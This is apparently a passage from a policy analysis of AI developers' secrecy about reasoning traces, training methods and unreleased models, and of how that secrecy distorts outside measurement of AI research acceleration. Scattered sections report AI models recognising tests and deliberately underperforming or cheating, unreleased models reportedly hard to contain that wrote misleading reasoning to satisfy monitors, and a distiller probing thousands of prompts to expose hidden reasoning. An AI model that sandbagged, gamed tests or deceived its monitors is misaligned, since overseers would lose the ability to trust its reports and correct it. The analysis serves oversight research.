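The totals cover periods too different to rank the campaigns by size. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over 14 days, while Moonshot averaged about 250,000 if its count covers three full months. By September, reasoning traces had become a main target. According to Anthropic, Alibaba sought the reasoning of two Claude Opus models and used it to train three versions of its own Qwen model. Alibaba also used Claude directly for AI research, including work on model architecture and reinforcement learning environments.

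Few of the accused companies' replies are on record. None of the three companies named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its article. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times by 25 June. It quotes Tian Feng, former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who regards the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and points out that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of accused companies less than three months later. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned in September of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

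Some critics outside China suspected lobbying. TechInformed cites Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, who suggested that Anthropic might have gone public to build a case against selling more chips to Chinese companies. Anthropic had made that case in the disclosure itself, arguing that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and that people who credit Chinese developers' rapid progress to innovation wrongly conclude that export controls have failed. Erik Cambria, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, objected instead that the line between legitimate use and exploitation is often blurry. American developers are also open to a charge of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on text scraped from the internet. Just Security discusses this charge, though it argues for sanctions.

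A lobbying motive alone doesn't discredit the figures, since a company can lobby with accurate ones. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't check them. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations, but the underlying logs are private.

The US government has since backed the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six developers and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. The advisory makes at least one serious error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and R1 was already public in January 2025. The agencies may have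 mixed up several versions of DeepSeek's models.

Large-scale copying very probably took place, because three companies and three agencies report it. How much it helped is far less certain. Just Security, despite favouring strong action, accepts that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the copying company's skill.

### How much protection hiding provides

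Anthropic tested how well summarising reasoning traces protects against distillation by training one student model on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summarised traces. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults, the student trained on full traces scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language news report.

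How much of the benefit a summary blocks depends on how well the student performed before distillation, which those scores don't show. If the student had started at a hypothetical 60%, full traces would have added 20.4 points and summaries 11.8, so summarising would have blocked about 42% of the gain. If it had started at a hypothetical 70%, the gains would have been 10.4 and 1.8 points, and summarising would have blocked about 83%. In either case, a distiller would gain less from summaries than from full traces, but it could still learn from them.

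A summary also protects a model's reasoning only if the original stays hidden, and some distillers managed to obtain it. Anthropic's September report describes one developer that tried more than 12,000 requests to see which would expose Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the developer based a larger campaign on the few that worked. Xint's discovery at OpenAI could likewise have made distillation cheaper, though security researchers made it, not a competitor.

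Anthropic responded by adding restrictions on access to stored reasoning, improving detection and tightening limits on accounts that keep trying. On 12 October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that these measures had cut the data harvested by about 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's equivalent figure for reasoning tokens, "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

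If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell in the same proportion, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain over three months. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples for its distilled models in 2025. The comparison is rough because an exchange with Claude isn't necessarily a usable training example, but even a 99% reduction might leave enough to be useful. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. The measured reduction may also leave out distillation that Anthropic failed to detect.

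Distillers also have other sources. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Martindale says such purchases are harder to stop than direct attacks. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, but gave up because the safeguards were spoiling its results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model. Distillers may therefore respond to one developer's precautions by turning to its less careful competitors.

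A company loses revenue when it protects its reasoning traces, because distillers pay for their tokens. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. Some legitimate developers also have to change their software to suit the new restrictions, and the filters occasionally block innocent requests. Anthropic's willingness to accept these drawbacks is better evidence that traces are commercially valuable than a statement that they are sensitive.

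Developers have little legal recourse against distillation. TechInformed cites lawyers who doubt that a developer holds copyright in its model's outputs, since US copyright requires a human author. A developer can enforce its terms of service, but that is difficult against a company in China that used false names.

Withholding a model from release has so far worked better against distillation than hiding its reasoning traces. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. The threat of distillation gives developers another reason to keep their most capable models internal.

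### What outsiders lose

A reasoning trace can show how a model completed a research task, whereas a test score shows only whether it did. In a test that Anthropic runs repeatedly, a model has to make a small training program run faster. It could get the same score by working out a new technique, recalling a published one, trying hundreds of settings until something helps, or exploiting a mistake in how the test measures time. The first would suggest that the model could contribute ideas to AI research, while the last would suggest only that the test has a flaw. A summary of the trace might obscure the guess or shortcut that an evaluator most needs to see.

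Traces can also reveal whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that does might behave more carefully than it would in actual use inside the company, or deliberately do badly, so its score would be a poor guide to its behaviour there. The score would understate the model's research ability if it failed on purpose and overstate it if it cheated undetected. Both errors are much harder for outsiders to detect without traces.

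OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's reasoning traces when METR evaluated the model in 2025. METR found passages in which GPT-5 recognised that it was being tested, which the scores alone would not have shown. In return for access to sensitive information, METR had to let OpenAI's legal and communications staff approve the report before publication.

Private access of this kind fits OpenAI's original safety argument better than complete secrecy does. A few evaluators reading under a confidentiality agreement would put little pressure on a company to make its traces presentable, and they would give competitors nothing to train on. Traces are still imperfect evidence. In 2024 OpenAI said monitoring would be valuable if traces were "faithful and legible", meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer and that a person can understand them. A model may also do some of its reasoning without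 writing it down.

Defences against distillation can also interfere with ordinary testing. The three US agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. According to Anthropic, the signs of distillation include huge numbers of similar prompts that all target a narrow skill. A benchmark run can look much the same. An academic group that accidentally triggered this defence could publish scores that were too low without ever learning that the responses had been altered.

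Scores for the accused developers' models could instead be too high. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's replies as the work of its own model, Kimi, and that DeepSeek did something similar to some users of coding tools. Anyone who tested those models through the affected services may have unknowingly measured Claude and overestimated how close the Chinese developers were to the frontier. Testers can avoid this problem by running a model on their own machines, if its developer allows them to download it.

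## Unpublished training recipes and tools used only inside the company

Leading developers used to publish most of the training recipe for a new model. OpenAI's 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gave GPT-3's parameter count (175 billion), the amount of training text (300 billion tokens), the share of that text from each source, the learning rate and the total compute. With these details, rivals could try to reproduce the model, and outsiders could work out how much performance OpenAI had got from that compute.

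OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, from March 2023, is about a hundred pages long with its appendices but withholds details of the model's architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as the reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being, though he expected that to change.

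One graph in the GPT-4 technical report shows how carefully OpenAI chose what to disclose. It plots models' loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code against their training compute, to demonstrate that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's result from much smaller models. The graph gives loss in ordinary units, but gives compute only relative to GPT-4's. Readers can see that a model used a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but not how much either model used.

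Google followed in May 2023, when it withheld the model's size and architecture from its report on PaLM 2. In April 2025, after speaking to seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers, the Financial Times reported that the company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One current researcher could not imagine the company publishing its 2017 transformer paper today. That paper introduced the architecture behind nearly all current language models, including those of Google's competitors. Google DeepMind answered that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts can be true, because an embargo on a few commercially important papers would barely change the total.

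Six months is also at the long end of informal estimates of how long a method stays secret from rivals. By the time an embargoed paper appears, competitors may well have learned its main idea from a new employee or found it themselves. In that case, the embargo mostly delays people without those channels, such as academics and independent evaluators.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure this change with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives each developer up to 100 points, one for each kind of information it discloses about how it builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. In the first edition, which covered ten companies, the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Scores rose by an average of 21 points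 in the second edition (Stanford CRFM, 2024), and all eight developers that appeared in both editions improved. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that most of this gain had disappeared by December 2025.

| Developer | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
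| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | not scored | not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 |
| Midjourney | not scored | not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

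The fall in the average exaggerates the change. Several open developers dropped out of the index after 2024, and four companies with low scores joined it. Among the nine companies in both of the last two editions, the average fell only from 55 to 49. The researchers also revised their list of questions in 2025, so harder questions may explain some of that drop.

Of the nine companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, gained about 13 points on average, while the other six, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, fell from an average of about 50 to 35. The gap was even wider for "upstream" information, meaning whatever goes into building a model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that business-focused companies earned about five times as many points there as the rest. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes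 that transparency depends mainly on each company's own priorities rather than industry-wide incentives. But the gap suggests that incentives matter too, since a bank or an insurer may refuse to buy a model without knowing what data went into it, while a consumer rarely asks.

The index is only a rough guide to secrecy about research methods. It gives many of its points for disclosures about energy use, labour or a model's effects on society, which no competitor could use to train a better model. DeepSeek could therefore score 32, below Google and Anthropic, although it publishes far more about its methods than either.

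### What open-weight developers publish

DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the base model for R1, gives the details that OpenAI omitted for GPT-4. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The report explains how DeepSeek saved time by doing most of the arithmetic at low precision and how it kept chips busy while they waited for data from one another. It also gives the number of chip-hours each stage took. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek described two approaches that failed, which developers rarely do.

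Outsiders can check DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model against each other. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so V3 needed roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining, which works out to about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip, around a third of its rated speed at standard precision. That rate is ordinary for a large training run, so the figures are consistent.

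Other Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI and Alibaba, have published model reports with similar kinds of detail. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, goes further by releasing the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models.

DeepSeek described its training data only in general terms. Its well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments, so the cost of that work remains unknown, although the result is public. The omission matters for AI R&D acceleration because AI tools may reduce the cost of research and experiments long before they change the cost of a final training run.

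Publishing also makes more sense for a company that is behind, because a developer at the frontier has more to lose. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that closed models provide only a temporary advantage and that open work attracts talented people. Meta's record fits poorly with the idea that companies publish more when they are behind. It gave the compute and data totals for Llama 3 in a long paper in 2024, but released Llama 4 the next year without a comparable paper, even though it had fallen further behind.

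### How missing figures weaken estimates of algorithmic progress

Economists and AI researchers usually measure better methods by the compute they save. For a frontier model, an outsider has to work backwards from two quantities:

gain from methods = total gain in effective compute ÷ growth in physical compute

Suppose a developer trains a new model with four times as much compute as last year's model, and the new model performs as well as last year's recipe would have with 12 times as much. Better methods then account for the remaining factor of three.

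When the developer publishes neither compute figure, outsiders have to estimate both from chip purchases, electricity use, prices or leaks. If each estimate could be twice or half the true value, physical compute might have grown 16-fold or not at all, or by any amount in between. If it didn't grow, methods improved twelvefold. If it grew 16-fold, methods became slightly worse and the developer made up for it with chips.

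The uncertainty shrinks over longer periods. If the same two errors apply to models released four years apart, with the same yearly growth, the possible gain from methods ranges from 2.1 to 4.2 times a year. Outsiders can therefore estimate a long-run trend reasonably well with poor data, but it is much harder for them to detect a recent change in that trend, such as AI R&D acceleration.

The long-run estimates rest largely on models from the more open period. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), analysed models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their range was 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. Even with unusually good data, the pace could double and still be within that range.

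Secrecy about training data also makes it hard for outsiders to tell why a model improved. A developer might buy better textbooks, pay experts to write solutions, or train on the outputs of a larger unreleased model. Each makes the final training run look more efficient. In the last case, the apparent saving leaves out the compute used for the larger model, and outsiders who don't know about that model will credit the gain to a better algorithm.

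Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model's training compute harder to estimate. The formula of six operations per parameter per token describes pretraining, but during RL much of the compute goes to generating attempts at tasks, many of which contribute little to the final weights. An estimate therefore requires the number and length of those attempts as well as the model's size and the amount of pretraining text.

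### AlphaEvolve

Companies can also withhold the tools they use for research. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-documented case because Google eventually published how it worked and what it saved.

AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores any new version automatically. Google's Gemini models then propose edits, with a fast model supplying many ideas and a stronger one supplying fewer, better ones. AlphaEvolve runs each edited program, records its score and puts some of the best programs into the next prompts for Gemini to improve. The method only works when software can do the scoring, so it is well suited to chip code but not to choosing research topics.

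Google used it on several parts of its own computing system:

- In data centres, a job can leave a machine with idle processors but no free memory. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for assigning jobs that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.
- It made an important matrix multiplication routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.
- It sped up another routine, which handles the attention step in transformer models, by up to 32.5%.
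- It proposed a simplification to a circuit in one of Google's future AI chips, and the chip's designers accepted it.

The second result illustrates Amdahl's law. If making the routine 1.23 times as fast cut total training time by only 1%, the routine had accounted for about 5% of that time. Google also reported that this kind of work now took engineers days instead of weeks or months.

Google announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025 and said that its scheduling rule had already been in production for over a year. Google gave no starting dates for its other results. Competitors could already have learned the basic idea from FunSearch, a simpler system that Google DeepMind published in December 2023.

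Google kept quiet about an early case of an AI system improving the training of its own successors, which many people would have considered important. The measured effect was small. At RAND's estimate that better algorithms triple effective compute each year, 0.7% more computing capacity equals a little over two days of progress, and 1% less training time equals about three. An outsider who had known everything about AlphaEvolve in early 2024 would have had reason to raise their estimate of the overall pace of progress only trivially, if at all. The weeks saved for engineers may have mattered more, but Google gave no total.

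Google lost its exclusive use of the idea within weeks of publishing a paper on it. The company did not release the code, but independent programmers used the paper to build a working open-source imitation, OpenEvolve.

Anthropic staff were using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, by November 2024, about three months before Anthropic released it in February 2025. Its creator, Boris Cherny, told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer in 2025 that the company had been unsure whether to release it, because it might be worth more as an internal advantage.

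### Astra before its release

An unreleased model can give its developer a larger advantage than a single tool. On 5 September 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's Codex coding agent, wrote that Astra had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before it was generally available. He added that productivity had risen so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months and would launch the results at its developer conference instead of in mid-2027. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces the post.

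This is unusually direct testimony from somebody who could see the work, but Sottiaux was also boasting about a product his company had just begun to sell. His claim concerns product plans, which are closer to research output than to model progress. He didn't say how many plans had moved or how long his staff had been using Astra. A team can also finish one project early by taking people from another.

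The post still supports the limited conclusion that a senior manager believed sole access to a model was OpenAI's most valuable asset. He said so only after that sole access had ended, and outsiders could not have tested the claim before then.

Three days later, OpenAI announced that a next-generation model "significantly more capable" than Astra, working through about 10,000 agents at once, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Liberty points out that Astra may have come too late to help build this newer model. Even so, the dates show that customers who had just received OpenAI's best public model were already a generation behind its staff.

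Liberty also suggests that such a lead may "reproduce itself" if each unreleased model helps build the next before rivals catch up with the last. That depends on how much the models help and on whether competitors have unreleased models of their own. For example, Google might be behind OpenAI's public model but lose little if Google's private model is nearly as good.

### The measured gap at Anthropic

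Better evidence about the size of this lead comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts AECI scores for public and internal models, some identified only by labels such as "Model 2". The chart places each internal model at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used this chart to calculate how far the public was behind. Brinton subtracted the best public model's score from the best internal model's score for each day from late February 2026, when staff got access to an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got access to Model 4. The average difference was about 5 AECI points. It rises to 5.4 after allowing for the weeks when Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5, and falls to 4.5 in another variant of the calculation.

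The size of the Fable adjustment makes sense. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and the company restored them on 1 July (Fortune, *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored*, 2026). Those 19 days make up about an eleventh of the period, so to raise the average by 0.4 points, the gap must have been around 4.4 points wider while Fable was gone. That is a plausible difference between a Mythos-class model and the older Claude Opus models that customers had to go back to.

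The gap between internal and public models varied widely around its average of 5 points. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6, the best public Claude model when staff began to use it, by an estimate read off Anthropic's own chart in *Over eight months of progress in two*. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noted that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 later scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

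The average also depends on the dates chosen. Brinton's period begins on the day a large gap opened, which raises the average. If there had been no gap in January and most of February, starting on 1 January would lower the average to about 4. The period ends just as Model 4 arrived, which lowers the average by leaving out any new gap Model 4 created.

The average gap depends to a similar extent on what counts as "public". Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April but released nothing comparable to ordinary customers until Fable 5 on 9 June. If the gap for ordinary customers were 5 points during those nine weeks, counting Mythos Preview as public from April would reduce it to zero for that period and lower the seven-month average by about 1.5 points.

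Dating each model from when *most* employees could use it probably understates the gap. The team that trained a model had it earlier, and the people best able to use it for AI research may have been among the first to try it. If a company restricted its best model to a small group, that model might never appear on the chart.

The delay implied by a 5-point gap depends on the rate of progress. Anthropic's scores rose by 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year afterwards, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. The public would need about two months to make up 5 points at the recent rate, or nearly four at the old one. Two months is the better estimate because it assumes public models keep improving at the current pace. It also agrees with Redwood Research's informal example of a two-month lead. *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay about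 outside researchers' access to AI, guessed a longer lag of three to six months.

The AECI may also fail to measure some of what makes an internal model useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 but did much better on Anthropic's test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 the range of general skills that raise an index score, because customers would never use it. If so, Model 2's lead in AI research was larger than its lead in points, and that lead could grow without the index reflecting it.

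Brinton's figure is therefore a fair summary of the published chart, though the choice of dates and definitions alone could shift it by a point or two either way. It covers one company over seven months, and OpenAI has published no equivalent. The internal scores are useful for more than measuring the lag. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos, while the full series shows a lasting change of pace.

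### Why a model stays internal

Sottiaux's post shows that OpenAI benefited while Astra was unreleased, but not that it delayed the release in order to benefit. Developers have other reasons to wait, such as safety testing. OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022 and spent much of the seven months before its March 2023 release testing it and making it safer.

Turning a model into a product also takes time. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists misuse filters, interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal checks and extra training in skills that a model doesn't need for AI research, such as designing slides. Staff can use a model without most of this work, so a company that wants to move fast has a reason to put it off, even if it doesn't want to hide anything.

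A shortage of chips can have the same effect. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it offered the model at first only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The conflict between customers and research is likely to be sharper with larger models, because researchers can't use the chips that serve the public.

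In June 2026 the delay came from a government order restricting Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released and wanted to keep selling. Development inside the company continued, and *The Once and Future Fable 4* quotes a post by Andrew Curran saying that a more capable version of Mythos had finished training in the meantime. The order thus left Anthropic's staff with better models than the public had.

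By November, safety had become a more prominent reason for keeping models internal. On 24 November, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models that were far more powerful than any public one, were hard to contain in tests, and sometimes wrote misleading reasoning to satisfy human monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

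The sources are anonymous, and a few dozen people cannot speak for thousands of employees. They also have different interests, since some distrust their executives and fear that profit will come first. But in the replies Mills reports, the companies did not deny that much stronger models exist. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in general releases of new frontier models until the company had better filters against misuse (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

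A developer that delays a model's release for safety gets the same head start as one that delays for advantage, unless it also limits its own use of the model. Patel objects that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when it helps build its successor. A company that worries mainly about strangers using a model to make weapons can answer that its own researchers don't pose that risk. That answer doesn't address the fears Axios reported about models that deceive the people monitoring them, which apply inside the company as well.

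How a developer uses a model during the delay is therefore better evidence of its motive than what it says. A company worried about losing control would restrict the model's use in research. Anthropic has begun to do this on a small scale, with an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on capabilities. A shortage of chips would not explain a company's refusal to let a few outside evaluators test the model, because their tests would need only a tiny share of its computing power.

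A company may also have several motives for holding back a model, and they may change before its release. Patel expects the gap to grow because releasing a model is becoming more expensive and politically riskier, while faster research is becoming more valuable. The need for revenue works against this. A reader of *Model access for third-parties* doubted that AI companies could keep growing without selling better models, and its author gave only about a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last that anyone could buy. Whatever the motive, outsiders who want to measure acceleration can't test a model before its release, and they may not know that it exists.

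### Limits that remain after release

Even after a company releases a model, outsiders may not be able to tell what its staff can do with it. Anthropic restricted the use of Fable 5 for building competing language models, according to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, and at first didn't tell users when the restrictions applied. It later stopped hiding this but kept restrictions in place. Lambert then found it easy to check whether they affected a given piece of work (*Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*).

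These limits make Fable look worse at AI research than the version Anthropic's staff use. A silent restriction is particularly harmful to measurement because a tester would record a low score and have no reason to doubt it. After a visible refusal, the tester would at least know that the result is missing.

In the discussion below *Model access for third-parties*, a METR employee wrote that always having to work under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring AI research ability. Another participant said that Apollo Research, which also tests AI models for safety, had no access to Fable without the strict filters on AI research. A different developer, OpenAI, let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before release, so METR could measure that model's research ability more directly than Apollo could measure Fable's.

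## How withholding changes public estimates of acceleration

An outsider who can test only released models sees a developer's progress late. Lasting errors in estimates of acceleration come from changes in this delay, since a constant delay shifts every date by the same amount and leaves the measured rate of progress unchanged.

### The effect of the disclosure lag

Let C(t) be the score of a developer's best internal model at time t on some capabilities index, and let L(t) be the disclosure lag. The best public model, P(t), is as good as the best internal model was L earlier:

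P(t) = C(t − L)

The formula also covers internal models that never come out, as long as L measures how long ago staff first had a model as good as today's best public one. Differentiating gives the rate at which public scores rise:

P′(t) = C′(t − L) × (1 − L′)

The first term, C′(t − L), is the pace of internal progress at a time L earlier, so the public sees any change in that pace late. L′ is the rate at which the lag is growing. With a constant lag, L′ is zero and the public sees steady growth at its true pace, though at a lower level. If the lag grows by three months every year, L′ is 0.25, and a year of public releases covers only nine months of internal progress. If the lag shrinks, L′ is negative, and a year of releases covers more than a year of internal progress.

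Suppose a company's internal capability grows by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 20 points a year after that, so its true pace doubles. An outsider measures how much public scores rise between October 2025 and October 2026. If public releases lag internal progress by a constant three months, this rise reflects internal progress from July 2025 to July 2026. Three months at the old pace add 2.5 points and nine months at the new pace add 15, for a total of 17.5 points, or 1.75 times the old pace. If the lag instead grows from three months to six, the rise reflects progress only from July 2025 to April 2026, and the outsider measures 2.5 + 10 = 12.5 points, or 1.25 times the old pace.

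| Lag in October 2025 | Lag in October 2026 | Public gain over the year | Apparent acceleration | Gap between internal and public models at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 12.5 points | 1.25 | 10 points |
| 3 months | 3 months | 17.5 points | 1.75 | 5 points |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 20 points | 2.00 | 2.5 points |
| 3 months | none | 22.5 points | 2.25 | none |

With a constant lag, the shortfall is temporary. An outsider who started measuring in January 2026 would correctly measure 20 points a year. With a steadily growing lag, public progress first slows to 7.5 points a year for four months, because releases still reflect the old pace and are falling further behind. It then rises to 15 points a year and stays there for as long as the lag keeps growing at that rate.

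The lag would have to grow by six months every year to hide a doubling completely. It doesn't seem to have grown that fast at Anthropic, where the public was on average about two months behind for most of 2026. Because a lag can't be negative, one that stands at two months at the end of a year grew by at most two months that year, which would hide at most a sixth of a year's progress at the current pace.

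A gap in points is easy to misread because the same gap can represent different lags in time. In the third row of the table, the gap is 2.5 points at both the start and the end of the year, so public scores rise exactly as much as internal ones, but the lag halves. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index, or four months. If progress had been half as fast, the same 8 points would have been a lag of eight months. Researchers who study downloadable models for their reasoning traces face this delay in addition to the one between internal and public models.

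In practice, models are also released at intervals, so the lag grows by a month every month between releases and drops on release day. Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model more than three months before ordinary customers did, but a chart of generally available models shows the whole gain on a single date. Delaying a release by a month removes a twelfth of the progress an outsider would measure over a year, but a third of the progress they would measure over a quarter.

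The lag also adds to the time any statistical test needs to detect an acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a test that fits two straight lines to the scores of frontier models and flags an acceleration if the second line is much steeper. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling two to three months after the doubling began. A three-month disclosure lag would extend that delay to five to six months. The test also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations that contained no acceleration. On real scores, it found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the threshold of two. If the true figure was two, a lag that grew by only nine days a year would explain the shortfall, but so would ordinary noise. An evaluator who sees internal scores, as METR did at Anthropic, avoids the lag.

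### Selective publication of methods

Outsiders can also try to judge progress from the methods that developers publish. If developers withhold their most valuable methods, the published ones are a biased sample.

Suppose a company finds ten improvements in a year. Six of them make training 2% more efficient, three make it 10% more efficient and one makes it 50% more efficient. Together they make training 2.25 times as efficient (1.02⁶ × 1.1³ × 1.5). If the company publishes only the six small ones, outsiders can account for a gain of 13%. Even if they know there were ten improvements and assume the other four were like the published ones, they would estimate a gain of only 22%.

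These outsiders badly underestimate progress, but they may still estimate its acceleration correctly. If the company finds twice as many improvements of each size the next year, and again publishes only the small ones, the published gain is 27%. This equals the previous year's 13% gain applied twice, so outsiders correctly conclude that the pace has doubled. But if the company also becomes more secretive and publishes only six of its twelve small improvements, the two years look identical and outsiders miss the acceleration. The end of an embargo would have the opposite effect, because a backlog of old methods would look like a burst of new ones.

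Outsiders can also misjudge the acceleration if AI speeds up only some kinds of research. Suppose AI doubles the number of small improvements, which software can easily test, and has no effect on the larger ones. Outsiders judging by the published methods would then think the pace of progress had doubled when it had risen by only about 15%.

The effect of withholding on public estimates depends on how much companies gain from their secret methods. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They divided differences in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, each developer's own advantage, and factors specific to each model. Shared progress made compute 7.5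 times as effective over the period. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as small developers. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance, which suggests that secret methods matter most for small, cheap models.

This is good evidence against the idea that frontier companies owed their position in those years mainly to secret methods. It is weak evidence for or against a secret acceleration, because the analysis treats each developer's advantage as constant. If a company's private methods improved over time, the gain would appear as peculiarities of its later models, as Mertens and colleagues acknowledge. If several companies privately found the same method, the gain would count as shared progress.

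The estimates are also least certain for the most secretive developers. OpenAI is estimated to be about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the range within one standard error is 1.4 to 79 times. The estimates exclude reasoning models, the source of much recent progress, because there were no data on the compute they use to answer questions.

### Hidden compute and the remainder

For the largest closed models, Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates of training compute. In their results, GPT-4.5 looks inefficient by OpenAI's standards, more so than Llama 2 does by Meta's. If OpenAI had used a tenth of the estimated compute, more than half of that difference would disappear. Their main conclusion held when they removed the 16 models with estimated compute, but that also removed the closed frontier models for which secrecy matters most.

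The difficulty arises whenever somebody measures better methods by subtracting the effect of compute and crediting methods with the remainder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The variable k measures how strongly capability responds to compute when methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of those methods. The paper's central estimate of k is 0.168. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods accounted for about 0.30 of that, and the other 0.25 is what one would expect from compute growing about 4.5-fold a year.

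Suppose a developer stops publishing its compute, and outsiders assume its compute is still growing 4.5-fold. The table shows an ordinary year and two years in which that assumption is wrong.

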